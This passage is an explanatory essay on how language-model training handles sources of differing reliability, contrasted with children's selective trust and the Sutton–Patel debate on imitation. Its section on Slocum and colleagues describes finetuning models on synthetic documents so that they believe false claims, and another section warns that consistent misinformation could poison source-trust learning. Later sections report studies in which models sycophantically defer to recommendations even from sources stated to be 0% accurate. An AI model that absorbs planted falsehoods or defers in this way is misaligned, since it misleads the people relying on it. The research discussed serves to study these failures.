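The first sum on the right depends only on the corpus, so training can't change it. The last sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p and q are the same and positive when they differ. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each token the same probability of following that passage as it has in the corpus. The same holds for every other passage, so the ideal result of likelihood training is the corpus's conditional distribution.

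A real model only approximates this. Nearly every long passage occurs just once, so the model has to generalise from similar passages.

### A careful source and a careless one

"Uniform" can describe the loss or the trained model. A uniform loss weights every token equally. A model with uniform trust would give the same answer no matter which source seemed to be writing.

Suppose 100 documents state the year a bridge opened. A careful source wrote 20 of them and is right in 95% of those. A careless source wrote the other 80 and is right in 30%. All the documents that are wrong give the same year.

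| Source | Documents | True year | Wrong year | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| Careless | 80 | 24 | 56 | 30% |
| Both | 100 | 43 | 57 | 43% |

If nothing in the text indicates the source, the ideal model gives the true year a probability of 43% and the wrong year 57%. A model that gave the true year 95% would have an average loss on the year of 1.73 instead of 0.68. The objective therefore penalises a model for giving the true year a higher probability than its share of the corpus.

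Now suppose each document begins with its author's name. The name is a source cue, meaning anything in a text that indicates who produced it or how reliable it is. The ideal model assigns the true year a probability of 95% after the careful author's name and 30% after the careless author's name. The average loss falls to 0.53. The loss still weights all the documents equally, but the model can now lower it by treating the sources differently.

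A cue can also be indirect. Suppose 90% of the careful source's documents have footnotes, but only 10% of the careless source's do. Of the 26 documents with footnotes, 18 (69%) are by the careful source. The ideal probability of the true year in a document with footnotes is then 0.69 × 0.95 + 0.31 × 0.30, or 75%. To predict well, the model has to do something equivalent to inferring the author with Bayes' rule.

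Likelihood training still provides no reason to prefer the careful source when someone wants to know the truth. If the bridge had really opened in the year we have called wrong, but the 100 documents were unchanged, training would produce the same model, because the loss depends only on the text. Even if the model could separate the two sources perfectly, nothing in the loss would indicate which one to believe. Asking the model for the true year doesn't solve this, because likelihood training only teaches it what tends to follow such a question in the corpus.

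Other text can help, such as a dated photograph caption that agrees with the careful source. The distribution of the errors also matters. If the 57 errors were spread evenly over eight different years, the true year would still get 43%, but it would be about six times as likely as any other. A program that always chose the model's most likely answer would then be right.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested whether models favour correct answers more than this effect of scattered errors would explain. The researchers trained models from scratch on text containing both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems. They compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the errors their generator could produce, so a model that only matched frequencies would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters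 (the adjustable numbers inside it) scored 59% when the errors were random. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, and the researchers attribute the shortfall to the lengths of the solutions. Training therefore modestly favoured the truth over random errors, but not over a consistent falsehood of the kind the careless source repeats.

### Inferring who wrote a text

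*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) provides early evidence that models infer something about authors. Andreas generated a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each listing ten propositions. A third of the authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. The articles didn't identify their authors.

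Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of an encyclopedia written by three types of author. The first type believed one set of propositions, the second believed another, and the third believed everything in both. Although the encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent, the articles the network produced mostly resembled the work of one author: 31% fitted the first type, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token could identify the type of author 98% of the time. That is about the highest accuracy possible if each token is one proposition and the first two sets are equally large and don't overlap. In that case, an author who believes everything would write five propositions from a single set one time in 16, and those five would look the same as the work of an author who believes only that set.

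The network also used this information. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of its output consisted of that author's propositions.

He describes similar results in models trained on real text. In a 2017 study by Radford and colleagues, a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, without their star ratings, developed one unit whose activity predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, also adjusted its predictions to what a character would know. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 predicted that Pat would expect a bowling ball and a leaf to fall at the same rate in a vacuum. It predicted that Pat would expect the ball to land first when the prompt said that Pat had never seen this demonstrated.

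Andreas doesn't claim that the network held any author's beliefs. It could continue a text as any of the three authors would, and nothing in its training favoured one of them. Similarly, in the bridge example, a model that infers what an author is like will continue a careless document carelessly.

### Learning which labels to trust

A model that predicts each source well might still absorb the same amount from all of them. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary training can change this. They used finetuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of text.

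The training text contained made-up aliases for famous people. For example, the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" meant that xyz was Cleopatra, and the random string "qwerty" tagged the source. Other documents asked and answered questions about the aliases, such as what xyz did. The answers always agreed with definitions that had one tag and contradicted those that had another. The model could therefore predict the answers better by learning the aliases from the first kind of definition.

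The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one, but without questions. When tested, the model's answers matched the definitions with the reliable tag more often. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The model had predicted the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, so it hadn't simply failed to learn the unreliable ones.

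This resembles preschoolers' selective trust more closely than author inference does, because how much the model learned from new text depended on the past reliability of the text's tag, even though the loss weighted both tags equally. The difference between the tags disappeared when they no longer predicted which definitions fit the answers.

It is less clear that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. When the researchers asked directly whom an alias referred to, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this. When they trained the model on everything at once, however, it did best on definitions with the reliable tag. The model's distrust of the unreliable tag may have affected the results more than its trust in the reliable one.

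The researchers couldn't determine the mechanism either. The first stage may have left the model in a state where learning a definition with the reliable tag also changed its answers to related questions. They found some evidence for this in the directions of the updates. The effect also weakened when they averaged each update over more examples, but so did performance in general.

"Reliable" in this experiment meant consistent with other training text. Consistent text is usually true, but a widely repeated conspiracy theory is also consistent with a lot of text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that such material could poison a model that learns trust this way. They used only artificial data, so their experiment shows that ordinary training can produce source-dependent learning, but not how much of it happens in pretraining.

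### Adding web addresses

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, added a real source cue to realistic pretraining. For the first 90% of training, they put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. They computed the loss only on the document text, weighting each token equally, as usual.

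A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. A model trained normally scored 55.7% after the same number of tokens and reached 56.7% only after 240 billion, so the method matched normal training with a third less data. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, but they found improvements across several model sizes and three corpora.

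The domain also affected the trained model's answers. The table shows its scores on four tests when the researchers put different domains before the questions.

| Domain before the question | Easy science | Hard science | Common sense | Open-book science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| boards.4chan.org (an anonymous forum) | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| www.factmonster.com (a trivia site) | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

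This resembles the bridge example, where the author's name changed the probability of the true year. The model had learned to answer differently after different domains, but the researchers, who already knew which domain was better, had to choose the trivia site.

The gain in efficiency doesn't require the model to judge sources. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, the average was still 56.7%, so knowing which documents belonged together was enough. Labels for a document's topic worked almost as well (56.6%). The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned to rely more on useful groups or just organised the corpus better.

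### When a training document says it is false

A plain warning turns out to be a surprisingly weak source cue. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, finetuned models on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that all supported a false claim. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their standard procedure used 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and a model with 70 billion parameters. Afterwards, the model usually repeated the claim, applied it in related tasks and defended it when another model argued against it. (The researchers call this belief, in the sense that the model treats the claim much as it treats genuine facts.)

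The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version identified the false parts. These warnings reduced belief only in egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For more plausible claims, they made little or no difference, even though the model easily recognised that the documents were false when asked whether they were trustworthy.

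The standing of the people and institutions in the documents made no difference either. When Slocum and colleagues replaced them with famous ones, believable fictional ones, or none, the model absorbed the claim to the same extent. Replacing technical language with everyday language did reduce belief on some tests, but it changed much more about the documents than their source.

These results seem to conflict with those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, possibly because the training differed. In their experiments, the tags had earlier indicated which definitions would help the model predict other text. The warnings had no such link to other text in the finetuning data, and nothing there penalised the model for repeating the claim once the warning was gone. A model may need examples in which ignoring a labelled document leads to better predictions. This explanation is untested, and it doesn't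 account for why everything the model had read about false statements in pretraining wasn't enough.

One intervention did work. The researchers trained the model on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the false claim was true. When they removed the instruction for the test, the model no longer treated the claim as true. They suggest that training had changed how the model played a role but not its ordinary answers.

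### Sources in the prompt

Models can also use a source cue in a prompt, the text someone gives them along with a question. Experiments with prompts leave the model's parameters unchanged, so they show how a trained model uses a cue but not how it learns from documents. Most of the models tested had also been trained further after pretraining, so likelihood training alone may not explain the results.

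In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product, so the models couldn't have learned the answer in pretraining. They compared each model's answers with and without sources for the tables. Eleven of the 13 favoured both government agencies and newspapers over individual people and social media accounts. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. A model can respond to who made a claim and still be influenced by how often it appears, much like the model that sees the careless source's 80 documents without names.

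Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found that models' answers depended very little on the reliability of real news sites. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a particular site had given another figure, between a third of the true value and three times it, and asked again. Across 132 sites and nearly 670,000 trials, the correlation between how far a model changed its answer and the site's reliability was only 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the site's popularity.

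The two studies differ in ways that may explain this. Schuster and colleagues compared broad types of source and made the model choose between two claims, while Ashkinaze and colleagues used sites of a single type and presented one claim at a time. Children also can look more discerning when they have to choose between two informants. In addition, a news site's general reliability is a fairly weak guide to whether it has the right figure for a specific statistic, such as the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984.

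Ignorance about the sites was only part of the problem. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site before answering again, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with an established measure of reliability. Asking for ratings raised the correlation between actual reliability and the change in the answer to 0.09. The change in the answer correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings, so the models only partly followed their own judgements.

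Stating a source's accuracy gives a model a much clearer cue. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the question and a wrong answer the same but varied the percentage of earlier questions the source had supposedly got right. Models followed the source more often as the percentage increased. They were right to adjust in that direction, but the result doesn't show that they adjusted by the right amount.

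Bayes' rule gives the right amount. On a question with four options, suppose a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If it recommends D, the odds of D against any other option should be multiplied by

r / [(1 − r) / 3]

At 25% accuracy this equals one, so the recommendation should make no difference. At 0% it equals zero, so the model should rule out D. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models on 200 pairs of questions and found that both moved substantially towards the recommended answer at 25% and even at 0%. They moved towards it more at 1% than at 5%, although the recommended answer should have less support at 1%. The models seem to have treated any recommendation as a reason to choose that answer, and used the stated accuracy only to adjust how strong a reason it was.

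Direct instructions to disregard a source don't always work either. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models were told to summarise two sources and ignore the unreliable one. In two of the comparisons, the unreliable source still influenced 43% and 32% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, and 29% and 20% of those by GPT-4o.

Relying heavily on the source can be a mistake too. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studied models that process both images and text, and found that a news brand affected their credibility judgements about 1.8 times as much as the content did. The models rated a well-regarded brand as credible even when the article had obvious warning signs, and a poorly regarded one as not credible even when its article was well sourced. They could assess the quality of the sourcing when asked about it separately.

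### How developers change the weights

Developers rarely give equal weight to all the training data they can collect. They discard some documents, which sets their weight to zero, and repeat others, which multiplies their weight. The loss for each remaining copy is still calculated the same way, but the total loss is now minimized by the conditional distribution of the altered corpus. The table applies this to the bridge when no source cue is present.

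| Training data | True year | Wrong year | Probability of the true year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 documents, once each | 43 | 57 | 43% |
| 60 careless documents removed at random | 25 | 15 | 63% |
| Careful documents repeated four times | 100 | 60 | 63% |
| Careless errors were copies of one page, and only one is kept | 43 | 2 | 96% |

Removing careless documents and repeating careful ones have the same effect here because both give the sources equal weight overall. In practice, repeating documents can work less well than using more different ones. When Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training constant but used 2,000 documents many times instead of 40,000 once, belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%. Plausible claims needed far fewer different documents.

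*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a technical report on a model for Indian languages, gives a current example of filtering. The developers first removed exact copies and then near copies. They scored every Indian-language document for quality and sorted it into a high, medium or low tier. Some checks could reject a document whatever its score.

The score's inputs included length, repetition, boilerplate, link density, safety signals and how predictable the text was to a language model. None of these directly measures whether a document is true. They would remove a careless source that published garbled text but not one that wrote fluently. Removing copies doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since true statements get copied too, but it does stop copies from counting as separate sources.

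Other filters use a closer proxy for reliability. Gao and colleagues describe some that select text resembling Wikipedia and others that use another language model to rate how educational each document is. Developers can also change how much of the corpus comes from each kind of source. In each case, much of the judgement about what to trust comes from the developers or from the model they use as a filter.

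### Rewarding the right answer

After pretraining, developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people, a model trained to predict people's ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Unlike likelihood training, this provides a signal that one answer is better than another, even if the better one appears less often in the corpus.

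A common version also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If p is the earlier probability of an answer, r is its reward and λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty, the best new probability is proportional to

p × exp(r / λ)

In the bridge example, suppose the true year earns a reward of 1, the wrong year earns nothing, and λ is 0.5. Training then raises the probability of the true year from 43% to 85%. But if the people giving the rewards believed the wrong year, the same training would raise the probability of the wrong year from 57% to 91%. After reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy therefore depends more on the reliability of the people giving the rewards and less on the reliability of the corpus.

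Rewarding correct answers also doesn't necessarily teach a model to weigh sources, because the model can often earn the reward by already knowing the answer. The results of Ashkinaze and colleagues fit this, although they didn't test the effect of any particular kind of training. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model they studied, kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them, compared with 58% for the much older GPT-3.5. But GPT-5's sensitivity to the site's reliability was no better than average, at 0.03.

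Training or testing a model to choose between sources requires questions where the source matters. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that lists this choice as an unresolved problem, proposes asking the same question with a verified update, with a plausible false update and with insufficient evidence. Researchers would vary the source's authority separately from how persuasively it makes the claim. They would count both how often the model changes its answer when it should and how often it does so when it shouldn't, because a model that accepts every correction would score well on the first count.

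## Does children's imitation count for or against learning from human data?

Children learn a great deal from other people, and language models learn almost everything from text that people wrote. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 episode of his podcast, Patel suggested to Sutton that children start out by learning from imitation, and Sutton replied, "No, of course not."

### The exchange between Sutton and Patel

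Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks language models are a dead end because they learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. Patel thought human text could give a model a good starting point for learning from experience. He offered children as a precedent, since they copy their mothers' sounds, then words they don't understand, and later skills such as hunting.

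Sutton saw nothing like this in infants, who wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which movements to make. He said that supervised learning, in which a learner receives the correct output for each input, "is not something that happens in nature", and pointed out that squirrels don't go to school.

He has a point about infants' movements. A baby who hears "ball" knows how the word should sound, but nobody can show her how to move her tongue, so she has to find movements that produce the sound. This is closer to emulation than to imitation. Training gives a language model more information, because its output is a token and the corpus contains the exact token it should have produced.

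Sutton's denial is too strong as a claim about infants in general, though. Most of Meltzoff's infants copied the head touch after only watching it, so they couldn't have learned it by trial and error. But Sutton had asked about the first six months, and the evidence for imitation at that age, such as newborns sticking out their tongues, is much weaker.

Patel then cited Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how culture evolves. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and no one could work them all out alone. Young hunters have to copy their elders, perhaps with small adjustments, and the knowledge builds up over generations. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

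Patel and Sutton disagreed partly about what needs explaining. Patel wanted to know how people came to make semiconductors, which no other animal can do, while Sutton was more interested in what people share with squirrels. Copying could be a late and minor addition to animal learning and still account for most of the difference between a squirrel and an engineer.

### Is predicting a token a kind of reinforcement learning?

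In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel conceded that people don't absorb culture by predicting the next token, but argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other. On this view, predicting a token is a very short episode of reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how good the prediction was.

Whether this is right depends on the reward. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the next token, maximising it is the same as likelihood training. If the model instead guesses one token and gets a point for a match, the two methods lead to different results. In the bridge example, likelihood training without source cues gives the wrong year a probability of 57%, but a model rewarded for matches would score highest by guessing that year every time. It would then match 57% of the documents, compared with 51%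 if it guessed each year as often as the corpus gives it.

Neither reward favours the true year, and the model's guess has no effect on which token comes next. Sutton had raised the second problem in the interview, saying that predicting tokens isn't a real goal because it doesn't change the world. By contrast, an infant who presses a lamp with her head finds out whether it lights.

Patel's practical argument is stronger. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes gives. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts will soon earn a reward, while one that solves it once in a billion attempts almost never will. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* argues that models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad through reinforcement learning, but could not have done so without first learning from human text.

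Patel also compares two programs that play the board game Go. AlphaGo started from human games, and AlphaZero learned without them. Both became better than any person, and AlphaZero was the stronger. Human data can therefore be a useful starting point even if a later system does better without it. This defence of human data doesn't depend on how children learn.

### The argument from selective copying

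The research on children suggests a more precise argument against using them as a precedent:

1. People owe much of their competence to copying others.
2. When people copy, they infer other people's reasons and reliability.
3. Likelihood training involves no such inference.
4. So people's success with culture doesn't show that likelihood training can produce general intelligence.

Sutton's point that infants master a lot without copying is the best objection to the claim that people owe much of their competence to it. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) gives some examples. Infants roll and crawl before they walk, without first trying to move the way adults do, and even babies with hearing loss babble. Infants also learn from observation without copying anyone. Between 6 and 12 months, they get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own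 language and worse at distinguishing those of other languages. But nobody learns calculus or seal hunting this way, so the claim is reasonable for what people know and make, though much less plausible for seeing, moving and handling objects.

Henrich's example also counts against the claim that copying depends on inference. If nobody can work out why each step of a seal hunt is necessary, a young hunter does best to copy them all, including any that seem pointless. The best evidence that culture matters is therefore a case where inferring people's reasons is less important. Preschoolers also copy useless steps, which fits this pattern.

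Defenders of the claim can reply that a young hunter still has to choose whom to copy and tell which of that hunter's actions are accidents. Preschoolers can do some of this, since they prefer accurate informants and tend not to copy mistakes. But choosing a good hunter takes much less inference than working out the reasons for his actions. The evidence supports only a version of the claim in which people's copying depends partly on inference, and more so after about age four.

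A model can lower its loss by inferring who wrote a text, so it is wrong to say that likelihood training involves no inference about the source. But the loss doesn't reward the model for using that inference to find out what is true. A child who notices that an informant is careless can ask someone else, whereas a model that detects a careless author predicts more carelessness.

Learning more from reliable sources usually helps a model predict text too, but not when many people repeat the same mistake. A child who hears a common mistake can sometimes check for herself, and 4-year-olds trust what they have seen over the word of an informant who has always been right.

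With these changes, it follows only that people's success isn't evidence that likelihood training is enough. Likelihood training might still reach the same competence through a different mechanism. Planes fly without flapping their wings, and Patel suggests that supervised learning may be to human cultural learning what planes are to birds.

The same point follows from Bayes' rule. If people would have succeeded with culture whether or not likelihood training can produce general intelligence, their success isn't evidence either way. Children's success is still evidence about the data, because it shows that other people's words and actions contain enough information to make a learner competent, given a suitable way of learning. But children also handle objects, ask questions and see what happens, so their success doesn't show that text alone contains enough.

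### Gopnik on transmission and truth

Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who worked on the study of the squishing and shaking toy, gives a reason to expect the difference in mechanism to matter. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguish between passing on what people think and finding out what is true. People can successfully pass on an idea even when it is false. A learner who seeks the truth tests ideas against the world and changes them when they fail. They argue that language models are a technology for transmission, like writing, print and libraries, and that nothing in the models' training is designed to seek truth.

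Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that children overimitate and that they begin by believing most of what people tell them. But they think children's copying often serves an understanding of goals and causes, citing the head-touch experiment among their evidence. Their contrast is therefore between two processes, and a child who copies a useless step belongs in the same category as a language model.

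In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an October 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, Gopnik said that AI models still make things up because their objective "isn't about truth in the way that it is for even a little baby". Her host, the economist Tyler Cowen, objected that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could prove theorems and solve economics problems he had just invented. Gopnik replied that they reproduce patterns of reasoning found in text, like a child who has learned a formula for multiplication. She said she would be impressed if they designed experiments that revealed something new about the world. Cowen said they were already doing this in biology.

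Gopnik's reply about patterns is hard to test, because almost any solution to a problem, including a human economist's, reuses some earlier pattern of reasoning. Her point about experiments sets a better standard, because an experiment's result depends on the world and not on what people have written. Her description of the objective is incomplete. It fits pretraining and training on people's ratings, but when an automatic check rewards a correct proof or a working program, the objective does depend on whether the answer is right. Nobody knows what a baby's brain optimises, and Yiu and colleagues say that the details of children's learning algorithms are unknown.

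### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu and colleagues tested their distinction by asking people and models to choose a substitute for a missing tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but only the teapot would work, because you can trace around it. The researchers also asked separately which object went best with the compass.

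| Who answered | Chose the associated object when asked what goes with the tool | Chose the useful object when asked to do the job |
|---|---|---|
| 30 adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| 42 children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The researchers call the question about association "imitation" and the practical question "innovation". Nobody demonstrates an action in either, so a high "imitation" score shows only knowledge of which objects belong together. The contrast is clearest for text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, which chose the useful object much less often than the 33% expected from guessing.

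Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for this kind of innovation. GPT-4 scored nine percentage points below the children, but the evidence that it did worse is weak, because the reported standard errors give that difference a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 20 points. GPT-4 had also learned from images and from people's ratings, and the researchers couldn't tell which of these had helped it.

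Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that the children trailed the adults by more than GPT-4 trailed the children. Nobody took this as evidence that children can't innovate. Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems, each with two tempting but unsuitable objects, one irrelevant object and one that would work. They gave these to 296 British adults and several models from 2023 and 2024. Some adults and models saw pictures of the objects instead of their names, and others chose from nine objects.

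| Who answered | Four objects | Nine objects | Four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.2% | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o, assessing each object first | 86.0% | Not tested | 83.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assessing each object first | 81.0% | Not tested | 59.7% |

When GPT-4o assessed each of the four objects before choosing, its score did not differ reliably from the adults'. The adults did better with nine objects, but the researchers didn't ask the models to assess all nine, so part of that gap may come from the instructions.

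The answers to individual problems also show progress. In an earlier experiment with the same problems, GPT-3.5 never chose a wig to sweep the floor, because it treated a wig as something to wear. GPT-4o chose it every time and compared the hair to the bristles of a broom. But neither model did well when the task was to cut a cucumber into cubes and the right answer was a ruler, which 80% of people chose. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that solving this problem may take experience of handling rulers and soft food.

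These results undermine the 2023 conclusion more than they support a new one. The models' training data may have included descriptions of people using odd objects as tools, although the researchers tried to avoid familiar problems. The experiment also had no comparison group of children. GPT-4o's success shows that a system can do well at this task without a body, but because GPT-4o was trained further after pretraining, this success doesn't show that likelihood training was enough by itself. We can also infer little about the systems of 2026 from models this old.

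### Which blocks start the machine?

The other test in Yiu and colleagues' paper used a machine that lights up when someone puts certain blocks, called blickets, on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Four-year-olds who could experiment freely worked out which blocks were blickets and used them to light up the machine. Several language models received the children's observations in words but didn't work out which kind of rule applied. The models sometimes cited the researchers' published articles as the source of their answers, so even a correct answer might not have come from the observations.

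Later models did better with one kind of rule. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which agents built on language models reliably found the rule when a single blicket was enough to activate the machine, but failed when it took a combination. Adults have a similar bias, while young children explore without it. Failing to find the combination therefore can't show that a learner only transmits what others think, unless adults also only transmit what others think.

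### Combining advice with experience

According to Dupoux and colleagues, the larger difference is that children decide how to learn. A toddler with a new toy may try things at random, copy another child's goal or gesture, or follow an adult's instructions. A deployed model learns "essentially nothing", and engineers have to collect new data and choose how to train the next one. The researchers describe this as outsourcing learning to human experts. Trust is outsourced in much the same way, since developers decide which documents a model learns from.

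They propose a system with three parts. System A learns from observation, as in likelihood training. It handles large amounts of data well but can't select what to observe next and doesn't reliably separate causes from correlations. System B learns from the results of its own actions. It can find new solutions but needs many attempts. System M controls when each of the others is used and what data it receives. Observation can make action more efficient by supplying a simpler description of the world. In one study they cite, a program that first learned to summarise the images in Atari games then played as well as one given a description written by hand.

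This is a proposal, and Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an effective way to build such a system at scale. Their claim that deployed models learn nothing also leaves out what a model can learn from its prompt. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* compares learning from the prompt to human learning on the job, but agrees that today's models lack the continual learning that Sutton wants.

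Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built a smaller system that combines advice with experience. It plays simple video games made of coloured squares and has to discover the rules. It keeps 20 candidate sets of rules and revises them with Bayes' rule:

P(rules given experience and advice) is proportional to P(experience given rules) × P(advice given rules) × P(rules)

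The system measures how well a set of rules explains its experience by running those rules as a game and checking how often they produce what it observed. It measures how well they explain the advice by applying inverse planning to sentences instead of actions, using a language model to estimate how likely a player who believed those rules would be to write those words.

The researchers compared the system with 120 people on ten games. Advice from earlier human players reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the system. The same language model playing by itself solved at most one of a game's four levels, and none in seven of the ten games. A standard reinforcement learning program solved no levels within ten lives. The system also started with a language for describing the possible rules of such games, which the reinforcement learning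 program lacked, so these results don't prove that Bayesian inference caused the system's better performance.

Knowledge also built up when the researchers ran chains of ten players, each a copy of the system with only two lives and a message from the previous player. Performance improved over the generations in all eight games that the first player hadn't already mastered, although later players sometimes did worse in two of them. The chains show Henrich's process on a small scale, with each player testing the message it inherits.

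Wrong advice was harder to overcome. About 11% of the human messages contained errors. In one game, a message contained a false warning that green blocks were dangerous, and both the person and the system that read it avoided green blocks for the first three rounds. Other players touched them about five times on average in that period. False warnings like this can go uncorrected, because a learner who stays away never finds out that they are false.

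The system was vulnerable because it treated an adviser's beliefs as the real rules. Suppose it starts with a 20% probability that green blocks are deadly, and that players warn others about green 90% of the time if they think it is deadly and 10% of the time if they think it is safe. A warning then raises the probability to 69%. If the system allowed for advisers being wrong about green 20% of the time, the same warning would raise it only to 42%, and the system would have more reason to test a green block. Colas and colleagues say that such systems still need a way to judge how reliable advice is, which is what selective trust gives a preschooler.

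Sutton had a similar worry about future AI systems that share what they have learned. He told Patel that outside knowledge could change or even destroy the mind that absorbed it. Even a system that learned mainly from its own experience would therefore need something like selective trust once it began to learn from others.

### What today's systems can't settle

The strongest systems of 2026 were trained with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so their successes don't show what likelihood training can achieve by itself. Someone who agrees with Sutton can attribute those successes to the rewards, while someone who agrees with Patel can attribute them to the human text that made the rewards attainable. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* uses the reinforcement learning against Sutton, arguing that his description of models as only mimicking people no longer fits those that have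 also learned from checks on their answers.

Developers could separate the two contributions by testing a model at the end of pretraining and again after reinforcement learning, with the same problems and the same number of attempts. If the pretrained model could already solve a problem occasionally, reinforcement learning may only have made the solution more frequent. If it never could, the rewards probably added something. The comparison wouldn't fully separate the two if the pretraining corpus included text by earlier models trained with reinforcement learning.

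The order of training may matter too. Patel observes that evolution first produced an agent with goals, which can then imitate selectively, while developers start with a model that only imitates and give it goals afterwards. A child can therefore reject a bad example when she meets it, whereas a language model has already learned from the bad examples in its corpus by the time anyone rewards it for being right. Those rewards can correct only the mistakes that someone thinks to test for.
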